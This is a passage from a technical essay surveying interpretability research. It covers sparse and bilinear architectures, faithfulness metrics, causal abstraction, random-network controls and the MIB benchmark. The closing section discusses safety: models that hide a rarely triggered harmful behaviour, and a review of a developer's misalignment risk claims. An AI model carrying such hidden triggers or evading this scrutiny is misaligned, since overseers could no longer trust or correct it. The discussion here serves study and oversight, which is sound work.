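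Steering gave weaker results, because the random groups scored about as well as most of the candidates. Only one group did well on both tests. It seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, but the model judging the samples could not recognise the second-person corner. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Natural text has no known belief to compare with the activations, so a shape that looks right may still be tracking something else.

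## Architectures changed to be easier to read

Researchers can change the architecture to make a network readable from the start. Barez and colleagues list designs that attempt this with sparse features, sparse weights or sparse attention. Each design addresses a particular obstacle to interpretation, and most require more compute or reduce accuracy.

### Limiting how many neurons are active

An ordinary MLP can spread a feature thinly over many neurons. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues tried to discourage this with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which replaces the MLP's usual nonlinear function. If $z$ holds the inputs to a layer's neurons, neuron $k$ has the activation

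$$\text{SoLU}(z)_k=z_k\,\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The softmax makes the neurons compete. In a layer of four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same magnitude. SoLU turns the first into an activation of 3.79 on one neuron and the second into 0.5 on each of four. A feature with its own neuron is almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of its magnitude.

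According to the summary in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), more neurons then responded to a single understandable concept, and the models predicted text as well as before. But SoLU only shrinks spread-out features, and a normalisation step after it could scale small activations back up. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) cites Elhage and colleagues' own warning that lower activations can mask polysemantic neurons without eliminating them.

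In a mixture-of-experts layer, only the neurons in the chosen experts contribute. This leaves fewer neurons to examine but adds a router that must also be explained. Designers chose this architecture to save compute, and it does not limit how many neurons are active inside a chosen expert. Korznikov and colleagues cite evidence that these neurons remain polysemantic, and Cammarata found dense and mixture-of-experts models about equally readable.

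Korznikov and colleagues instead limit individual neurons. In each layer of their five-layer transformer, only the eight strongest of 8,192 neurons stay active on a token. They trained it and several dense models on simple children's stories. A language model then described 100 random neurons from each model and used the descriptions to tell passages where a neuron was active from passages where it was inactive.

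| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token | Accuracy of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest dense model | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Dense model with the same loss as the sparse one | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense model with the same width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Guessing would score 0.5. Width alone helped little, so most of the gain came from the limit. Matching a dense model's loss took eight times as many neurons.

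Small circuits reproduced single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons reproduce 95% of that probability. Across 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. Because the neurons are known, the model can also be used to test dictionary methods. A transcoder's writing directions matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for an SAE's.

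### Removing the nonlinearity

Even readable neurons are hard to analyse from weights alone, because a nonlinear function separates the matrix that reads from the matrix that writes. A bilinear MLP takes the gated neurons of current models and drops the SiLU, so that each neuron simply multiplies its two readings:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_k (x\cdot q_k)(x\cdot u_k)\,w_k.$$

Let $r$ be any output direction of interest, such as the unembedding vector for one token. The layer's effect along $r$ is then

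$$\text{MLP}(x)\cdot r=x\,B_r\,x^{\top}=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(x\cdot e_i)^2,\qquad B_r=\tfrac12\sum_k (w_k\cdot r)\big(q_ku_k^{\top}+u_kq_k^{\top}\big).$$

$B_r$ is a symmetric matrix, and $e_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. A researcher can calculate them without running the model on any text, and the largest eigenvalues show which input directions matter most for $r$. Suppose one neuron reads $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its output has a component of 1 along $r$. Its effect is $x_1x_2$, which is large and positive when both are large and have the same sign. The decomposition writes this as

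$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

In 2024 Pearce and colleagues extracted circuits from the weights of bilinear models. The algebra is exact for one layer, but it does not cover the softmax in attention or the division in normalisation. The eigenvectors it produces are also perpendicular by construction, so they cannot each match a single feature when features are in superposition.

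### Weight-sparse transformers

Sparse neurons can still have dense connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Weight sparsity also makes the residual stream's coordinates worth interpreting, because rotating the stream would fill the sparse matrices with non-zero entries.

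The models are small, GPT-2-style transformers trained on Python code, most of them with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest entries of every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The matrices start dense, and the number of nonzero weights allowed falls over the first half of training until about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. The models also keep only one activation in four at each point where a component reads or writes. A dense table maps each token directly to logits for the next token, so the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs.

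Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that removes as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 0.86 for the correct answer. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a component's access to one residual coordinate, and removing it means fixing it at its average. The nodes that remain form the task's circuit. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with equal pretraining loss. Removing the circuit's nodes while keeping all the others badly damaged performance on the task.

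The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is constant.
3. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

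The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections that its main components have to the rest of the network. Only some of its nodes have the same meaning across all of the training text.

In the circuit for nested lists, which decides between "]" and "]]", one head averages an open-bracket signal over the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for "]]". Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the unpruned model and dense models of similar ability make this mistake. This test is more convincing than the circuit's size because it covers the whole model on inputs outside the original task.

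### The cost, and bridges to ordinary models

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. Part of the reason is that chips are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights do not fill such blocks. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on the units that multiply dense blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues think better software would narrow the gap but that weight-sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

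Making a model sparser at a fixed total size shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it wider with the same number of non-zero weights shrinks its circuits and improves its predictions. The researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They suggest that combining weight sparsity with mixtures of experts might help, because each token would use only some of the weights.

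For existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside the dense one, with a bridge before every attention layer and MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that turns dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that turns them back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also runs hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through, which are trained to match the dense model's predictions.

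A researcher can then change one readable activation in the sparse model and translate that change to a dense model. In a four-layer dense model, this steeply raised the probability of a single quotation mark after a double one had opened the string. A similar change, meant to turn "return True" into "while True", raised the probability of a colon, but by less. Gao and colleagues chose both activations by hand and call the results preliminary. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that having to pretrain a special model is a downside, which they accept because the model has no interference weights.

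### What later work found in sparse models

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on simple English stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, though the advantage was slight on one of three tasks. But the pruning could also find circuits for behaviour the model did not have. In one nonsense task, the model should write "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes reached over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she".

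Some nodes also changed roles, including one that detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original. Normalisation contributed to the problem. Removing most nodes shortens the residual vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and magnifies whatever is left. When Drori kept the original model's divisors, the circuits had to be much larger. Gao and colleagues replaced the values of pruned nodes with averages, while Drori used zeros and thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits. The criticism concerns the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

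Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to explain single weights instead of circuits. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied repaired at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%.

| Model | Non-zero weights that reliably passed |
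|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

The two Drori models have the same architecture and training text, so sparse training probably caused the difference between them. A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it does, and even in the best model, 85% of the surviving weights had no reliable rule.

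### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata argues that ordinary improvements to a network can make it easier to read, without any sparsity constraint. His main example is InceptionV1, the image model with a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He blames both architectural problems, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse.

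Designers have since changed image models to help their deep layers learn. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with such improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. The best-known improvement is residual connections, which InceptionV1 lacks (Longon, 2025, *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*). Without them, each layer must use its own neurons to pass on everything later layers need, which is one way a late layer could run out of capacity.

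He also retrained the original architecture, and its deep layers were still messy, so better tools alone don't explain the change. Versions of the improved model spanning a 300-fold range in size were all broadly readable. A single neuron responded to many kinds of car in the small versions, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026) describes a harsher test. Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. Nothing could bypass this layer, so superposition should have packed unrelated features into the same neurons. The ten neurons were readable but broader, and one for curves and rings replaced ten curve detectors. According to the same article, Cammarata now interprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes, such as a fox's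 face or the front of a car.

The compression result is evidence against superposition in that layer. But curves are common in images, and in the toy model superposition appeared only when features were rare. Korznikov and colleagues got the opposite result from their sparse language model. When they trained a dense MLP to imitate one of its sparse MLPs, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. Both results can be right, because their dense MLP had to copy a function that already used thousands of separate neurons, whereas Cammarata's network could learn a coarser one. We don't yet know which case is closer to ordinary training on rare features.

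Earlier results from image models also conflict with Cammarata's view. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people who had seen examples could predict which images activate a unit in nine models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. Cammarata would presumably blame the tools, but a blind test of this kind on his retrained model would be better evidence than his own judgement of what is easy to interpret.

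### Whether the result carries over to transformers

Transformers already have residual connections and normalisation. If these made the difference, ordinary language models should be readable without further changes. The neuron studies at Goodfire and Anthropic partly support this, but they examined finished models rather than changing one part of a transformer's architecture and measuring whether its neurons became clearer. The InceptionV1 result is convincing because it came from that kind of test.

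The dense models of Korznikov and colleagues come closest to a test. They have residual connections and normalisation, and descriptions of their neurons scored only 0.565 to 0.667. But the models are tiny, and the descriptions came from a small language model that looked only at each neuron's strongest activations. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mess to tools like this.

The last layer of an image classifier is also easier to interpret because it sits next to a fixed list of object classes, so a neuron for one kind of car helps directly with the answer. In a language model, the neurons just before the output favour tokens, and a token can serve many purposes. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected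 that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models, an objection that would stand even if every neuron had a correct label.

### Using mechanisms to improve designs

Removing LayerNorm and adding gates to attention are both changes to the transformer based on what researchers found inside it. Findings have guided design most clearly in work on recall in models without ordinary attention. State-space models, like linear attention, compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size. They take little compute to run on long texts but had trouble with associative recall, in which a model given "A 4 B 3 A" should answer "4".

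In 2022 Fu and colleagues tested state-space models on several tasks, including one from the research on induction heads. The models struggled to recall earlier tokens and to compare tokens. A year later, Arora and colleagues found that recall explained 82% of the gap in prediction quality between attention and gated convolutions, a design related to state-space models. On recall, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated convolution model with 1.4 billion.

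Linear attention stores the product of a key and a value, and in the basic form both come from the same token. At the second position of "A 4 B 3 A", it stores "4" under "4", but to recall what followed "A" it must store "4" under "A". A one-layer transformer has the same problem, and Olsson and colleagues solved it by blending each key with the one before. A short convolution also solves it, by mixing each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. Fu and colleagues built a shift of this kind into their H3 layer, together with a multiplication for comparing tokens. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* later traced the success on recall of Mamba, a state-space model, to its short convolution.

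A second failure occurs when a key gets a new value. If a program sets a variable to 4 and later to 7, the basic layer adds the two, and reading the key gives 11. The delta rule, which Kimi Delta Attention uses in a refined form, stores only the correction:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t^{\top}\big(v_t-k_tS_{t-1}\big).$$

With $\beta_t=1$ and a key of length 1, reading the key afterwards gives exactly $v_t$, so the answer is 7.

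Neither component removes the limit on capacity. Suppose the state holds $n$ values under random keys of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. Reading key $j$ from the basic layer gives

$$k_jS=v_j+\sum_{i\ne j}(k_j\cdot k_i)\,v_i.$$

If the values are unrelated and equally long, the unwanted sum is typically about $\sqrt{(n-1)/d}$ times the length of $v_j$. With 128 dimensions, the sum is about half as long as $v_j$ at 33 stored values and about as long as $v_j$ at 129. Attention avoids the problem because it keeps every key and value. Arora and colleagues closed 97.4% of the gap by adding sparse attention whose pattern depended on the input.

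Here designers used an account of the mechanism to decide what to add, which most explanations of trained models have not made possible. This worked because researchers can define recall exactly and test it on a small scale. But the delta rule also made the layers harder to read, since it rules out a fixed table of token pairs. Nobody has yet shown that a layer can recall as well as attention, run as efficiently as linear attention and still have weights that a person can read.

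## How an explanation is tested and how it can be wrong

The explanation of recall that led to better linear-attention layers could be checked by measuring whether the new layers recalled more. Most explanations of trained models do not lead to a new design that can be tested this way, so researchers have to test them on the model itself. They need several tests, because an explanation can pass one and fail another.

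| Property | Question | Typical measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the explanation match what the model computes? | Ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains |
| Completeness | Does it cover the whole behaviour? | Ablate the same parts in the circuit and in the full model, and compare the effects |
| Minimality | Does it need all of its parts? | Remove parts, or compare circuits of different sizes |
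| Stability | Does it survive changes that should not matter? | Repeat the analysis with paraphrased prompts or new random seeds |
| Prediction | Does it help with new inputs? | Compare how well people forecast the model's behaviour with and without it |

A circuit that included the whole network would be perfectly faithful and complete, but it would explain nothing. A small circuit can reproduce the right answers and still leave out the backup heads that take over when others fail. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Prediction is the hardest test to pass by accident. The circuits for indirect object identification and nested lists both passed it when researchers used them to predict mistakes that the models turned out to make.

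### The ablation is part of the question

Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness with a ratio. If $m$ is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, the version that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use is

$$f=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{everything ablated})}.$$

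A ratio of 1 means that the circuit has the same gap as the model. The ratio has no upper or lower limit, and *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits with ratios of 3.48 and 0.07.

The score also depends on how one ablates the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored the circuit for indirect object identification in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Its original score of 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages. When they ablated individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%. Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those outside the circuit, lowered the score. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero.

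The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's gap is 2 on both. Averaging the gaps first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Scoring each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. On the real circuit, scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average close to 100% even if its gap doesn't match the model's on many individual prompts.

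The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct, as a compiled model shows. Its program computes what share of the tokens so far are "x", which requires the tokens' positions. In the version that Miller and colleagues tested, the attention head gets these positions through a direct connection from the input. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every text. Replacing it with zeros removes the positions, and the model fails. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under the second method but not under the first.

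Earlier researchers had judged three automatic search methods against the second circuit, although the methods used or approximated the first kind of ablation. None recovered that circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, all three methods found every connection. I take this as a reason to state what an ablation tests, not to give up on faithfulness scores. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences tests how the model picks between two names, while replacing them with zeros also tests how it determines that a name should come next.

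### Matching an algorithm by swapping its variables

A circuit shows which parts matter but not what algorithm they carry out. Causal abstraction can test a proposed algorithm. Suppose a network reads two pairs of symbols and should answer "yes" when the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm first computes $P$, whether the first pair matches, and $Q$, whether the second pair does. It then answers "yes" if $P$ and $Q$ are equal.

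| Run | Symbols | $P$ | $Q$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A A B C | true | false | no |
| Source | D E F F | false | true | no |
| Base with $P$ from the source | A A B C | false | false | yes |

To test the algorithm, researchers patch the activation they think represents $P$ from the source run into the base run and check whether the answer becomes "yes". Neither original run gives "yes", so the copied activation can't have produced it just by carrying over the source's answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agree on every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for swaps of this kind. A related method, causal scrubbing, swaps activations between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

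The network need not store $P$ in a single neuron. Distributed alignment search therefore learns an invertible map $\phi$ that rewrites the activation $h$ so that a few of the new coordinates represent $P$. A swap then produces the activation

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_{P},\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

Gradient descent adjusts $\phi$ to make the swaps give the algorithm's answers as often as possible. In the original method, $\phi$ is a rotation, so $P$ has to occupy a few directions in activation space.

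### A map that can fit anything

The definition of causal abstraction does not require $\phi$ to be a rotation, and a network might store a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is trivial without some limit on $\phi$, because any algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, that every layer preserves all information about the input, and that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it. The algorithm's steps must also fit into the network's layers in the right order.

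A layer that preserves the whole input determines the value of every variable in every algorithm run on that input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore compute $P$ from the layer and make it look as if the layer had stored it. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to the required answer. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to pass the information along.

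Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm was a simple one for indirect object identification, with one variable for the order of the names. When $\phi$ was a small invertible neural network, the model's output after a swap matched the algorithm's nearly 100% of the time, even in models with random weights that could not do the task. When $\phi$ was a rotation, the match was nearly perfect only in the trained model, and it improved as the model learned the task.

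The choice of map also affected where a variable seemed to be. In a three-layer network trained on the task with two pairs, rotations worked well for finding $P$ and $Q$ in the early layers but much less well in the third. With the flexible map, the difference between layers disappeared. A researcher who used only rotations might have concluded that the network no longer used these variables by the third layer.

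The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on unfamiliar inputs. The experiments used held-out examples, but these were of the same kind as the training examples. A practical safeguard is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If that works equally well, the result on the trained network is not evidence of what the network learned. This control would have exposed the problem in Sutter and colleagues' experiment, but it does not determine how flexible the map should be.

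### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

Strict limits on the map don't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" or "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$".

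They first ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

One neuron can have several readings. For example, if a neuron's activation is $a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, the neuron computes "$a$ or $b$" if any activation above 0 counts as "true", and "$a$ and $b$" if only 2 does. Both readings are correct about the neuron, but they lead to different accounts of the algorithm.

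Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where either one passed the swapping test. Both passed perfectly, in 159 places altogether. Choosing the smallest circuit did not identify a single explanation, because more than one tied for simplest.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although the researchers counted only some of the possible circuits. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

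These tests were easier to pass than those for a language model. XOR has only four basic inputs, and a circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right answers, even if its output values differed from the network's. Testing more varied inputs and requiring circuits to match the network's logits would rule out many candidates. But a language model also has vastly more candidates to begin with, so we can't assume that the problem disappears with scale. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks it does has to prove it.

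### Readable features in random networks

A network with random weights is also a useful control for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to distinguish tokens that activated the feature from tokens that did not.

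In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower, as in an earlier result from a one-layer transformer. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced every token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the test does not give high scores regardless of input.

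What it measures may have little to do with training. A random network still responds to a given token in a fairly consistent way, so an SAE can find a feature for that token, and such a feature is easy to describe. To check this, the researchers measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. The result is 0 for a feature that is active on a single token and $\log 8$ for one that is equally active on eight. In trained models $H$ rose from layer to layer, while in random ones it stayed low. A high value alone is no sign of a meaningful feature, however, because the control with random noise had high values too.

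Heap and colleagues' own measure shows a difference between trained and random models, and they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Still, their result means that a high average score for feature descriptions is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a model learned to use. Interventions are better evidence, since a random model has no useful behaviour for a feature to control.

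### Searching for the worst paraphrase

An average score can also hide rare failures, so adversarial ablation, as in VPD, searches for the worst case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applied the same idea to inputs. One might expect an SAE or transcoder to show mostly the same features for two sentences that mean the same thing.

They tested this in five open model families. For each sentence, they made minor paraphrases by replacing one word with a synonym, medium ones by replacing all the content words before a target word, and major ones by having a language model rewrite the sentence. The lowest and highest values of each activation coordinate across the paraphrases defined a box in activation space. An optimiser then searched the box for the point whose 20 strongest features differed most from the original 20. They measured the overlap between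 the two sets as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either, so keeping 15 of 20 gives 15/25, or 0.6.

| Average overlap over layers | SAE, minor | SAE, major | Transcoder, minor | Transcoder, major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
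| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | – | – |

An overlap of 0.13 corresponds to about 5 of the 20 features, and 0.79 to about 18.

The figures in the table describe a worst case for nearby activations, and ordinary paraphrases may have a much smaller effect. Two sentences whose activations differ in all 768 coordinates of GPT-2's residual stream define a box with $2^{768}$ corners, at most two of which are the sentences themselves. The optimiser can pick a point in the box that no text produces. In the paper's main example, features for biology disappear from a request about how someone could "culture a sample". The permitted change was as small as "someone" to "somebody", but the optimiser found the point in the box where the features disappeared.

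Stable features are also worthless if they are wrong. A transcoder that always showed the same 20 features would have a perfect overlap. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bounded the difference between the model and its replacement. For a transcoder, they look for the smallest $\delta$ for which they can prove that

$$\max_i\big|\text{MLP}(h)_i-\text{TC}(h)_i\big|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } h \text{ in the box}.$$

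Testing individual points cannot prove this, so a verification program passes the whole box through both networks. It replaces each nonlinear function with a straight line plus an allowance for the error, which gives a guaranteed upper bound. A search for bad points gives a lower bound. Both bounds grew in later layers, so the allowances for error do not fully explain the increase.

When Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned an SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 to keep the error small throughout each box, the guaranteed bound on the error fell by about 90%. The SAE also became sparser, with 14 active features on average, down from 74, but it reconstructed the original sentences slightly less accurately. The guarantee was still loose, and they could prove survival throughout the box for only two or three of the top 20 features.

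Ladner and Althoff point out that the model may cause some of the differences in features. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed on 21% of the minor paraphrases, and when the model's computation changes, a faithful explanation should change too. A cleaner test would use only paraphrases that leave the model's output and activations nearly the same, and check whether the features still differ. The guarantees also cover one layer at a time and, like compact proofs, become too loose when extended over many components.

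### A shared benchmark

Researchers used to test each new method on their own choice of tasks, models and ablations, which made results hard to compare. The MIB benchmark standardizes all three. Its four main tasks include indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and its four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers submit their circuits for scoring on a private test set.

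To avoid rewarding a lucky choice of circuit size, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at many sizes. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model's connections, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1\big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

CPR is higher for circuits that do the task well, while CMD measures how much their behavior differs from the model's, so 0 is best. Suppose $f$ is 0.5 for all circuits up to half the model's size and 1.5 for all larger ones. CPR is then 1, as it would be if every circuit matched the model ($f = 1$), but CMD is 0.5.

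Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report an open competition on MIB from November 2025. One team averaged the scores of several search methods. Another kept only connections whose effect had the same sign in repeated samples of the data. These are some of the CMD results:

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B |
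|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Average of several methods | 0.03 | 0.04 | – |
| Connections with consistent signs | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

Any serious method scores far better than random choice, but the recent gains are small and uneven. The scores can also make a method look better than it is, because they give little weight to small circuits. Since $k$ runs evenly from 0 to 1, circuits with less than 1% of the connections make up only 1% of the area. A method could fail completely on every circuit small enough for a person to read and still get a CMD of about 0.01.

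MIB also includes a small model trained to implement a known circuit. On this model, the best attribution method ranked a connection in that circuit above one outside it 81% of the time. Reproducing a model's behaviour is evidently easier than finding the connections responsible for it.

In the benchmark's section on variables, researchers look for where a model represents a given concept and test the location by swapping. SAE features did no better than single coordinates of the activation, and distributed alignment search did best. Nonlinear maps improved on the earlier results in the 2025 competition, which is the kind of gain Sutter and colleagues warn about. A private test set guards against maps that memorise examples, but scores for the same maps on random networks would make the gain easier to believe.

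### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Likewise, someone who wants to predict a model's errors or change one of its behaviours can use any explanation that works for that purpose.

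I find this convincing for predictions and edits, because researchers can test them directly. It works less well for claims about what a model does not do. For example, an explanation may contain no variable for whether the user is a child, while another that fits equally well might contain one. To rule out the variable, a researcher would have to show that no acceptable explanation includes it, which is much harder than finding one that leaves it out.

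Training a network on more tasks may reduce the number of possible explanations for each one. When Méloux and colleagues trained one small network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as they added gates, up to four, and then levelled off. A language model learns far more tasks than that, but it also has far more neurons, and in their experiments adding neurons increased the number of explanations. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so it is unknown which effect is stronger.

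## Whether safety work needs a complete explanation

Explanations of large models are incomplete and may not be unique, and researchers disagree about whether safety work requires better ones. Between December 2025 and December 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both announced that they no longer prioritize complete explanations.

### What a complete explanation would offer

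In a 2021 passage that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering transformers would help explain known safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built.

Ordinary testing is weakest on rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something harmful on one request in ten million. A test of 100,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of revealing the behaviour, but it will occur about 100 times in a service that handles a billion requests, and an attacker who knows the trigger can produce it at will. A complete explanation of the model's weights would include the trigger even if testing had missed it.

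A complete explanation would cover problems nobody had thought to look for, whereas a probe can find only the kinds of things someone has already labelled.

The remaining argument is that someone who knew the whole mechanism behind a behaviour could edit the model to remove that behaviour everywhere. Fine-tuning may suppress it only in situations like the training examples, because it changes whichever weights reduce the loss on those examples. The evidence for this argument is still slight, since ordinary fine-tuning with enough examples had fewer side effects than the hand-made emoticon edit.

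Developers cannot offer this kind of assurance today. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review, though it redacted nothing. Limited capabilities will not keep the risk low as models improve, so developers will need another basis for confidence.

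### Google DeepMind's case against it

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Nanda had contributed to that programme himself, writing TransformerLens and co-writing the 2021 framework for transformer circuits. He had already told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the programme's most ambitious version was probably dead.

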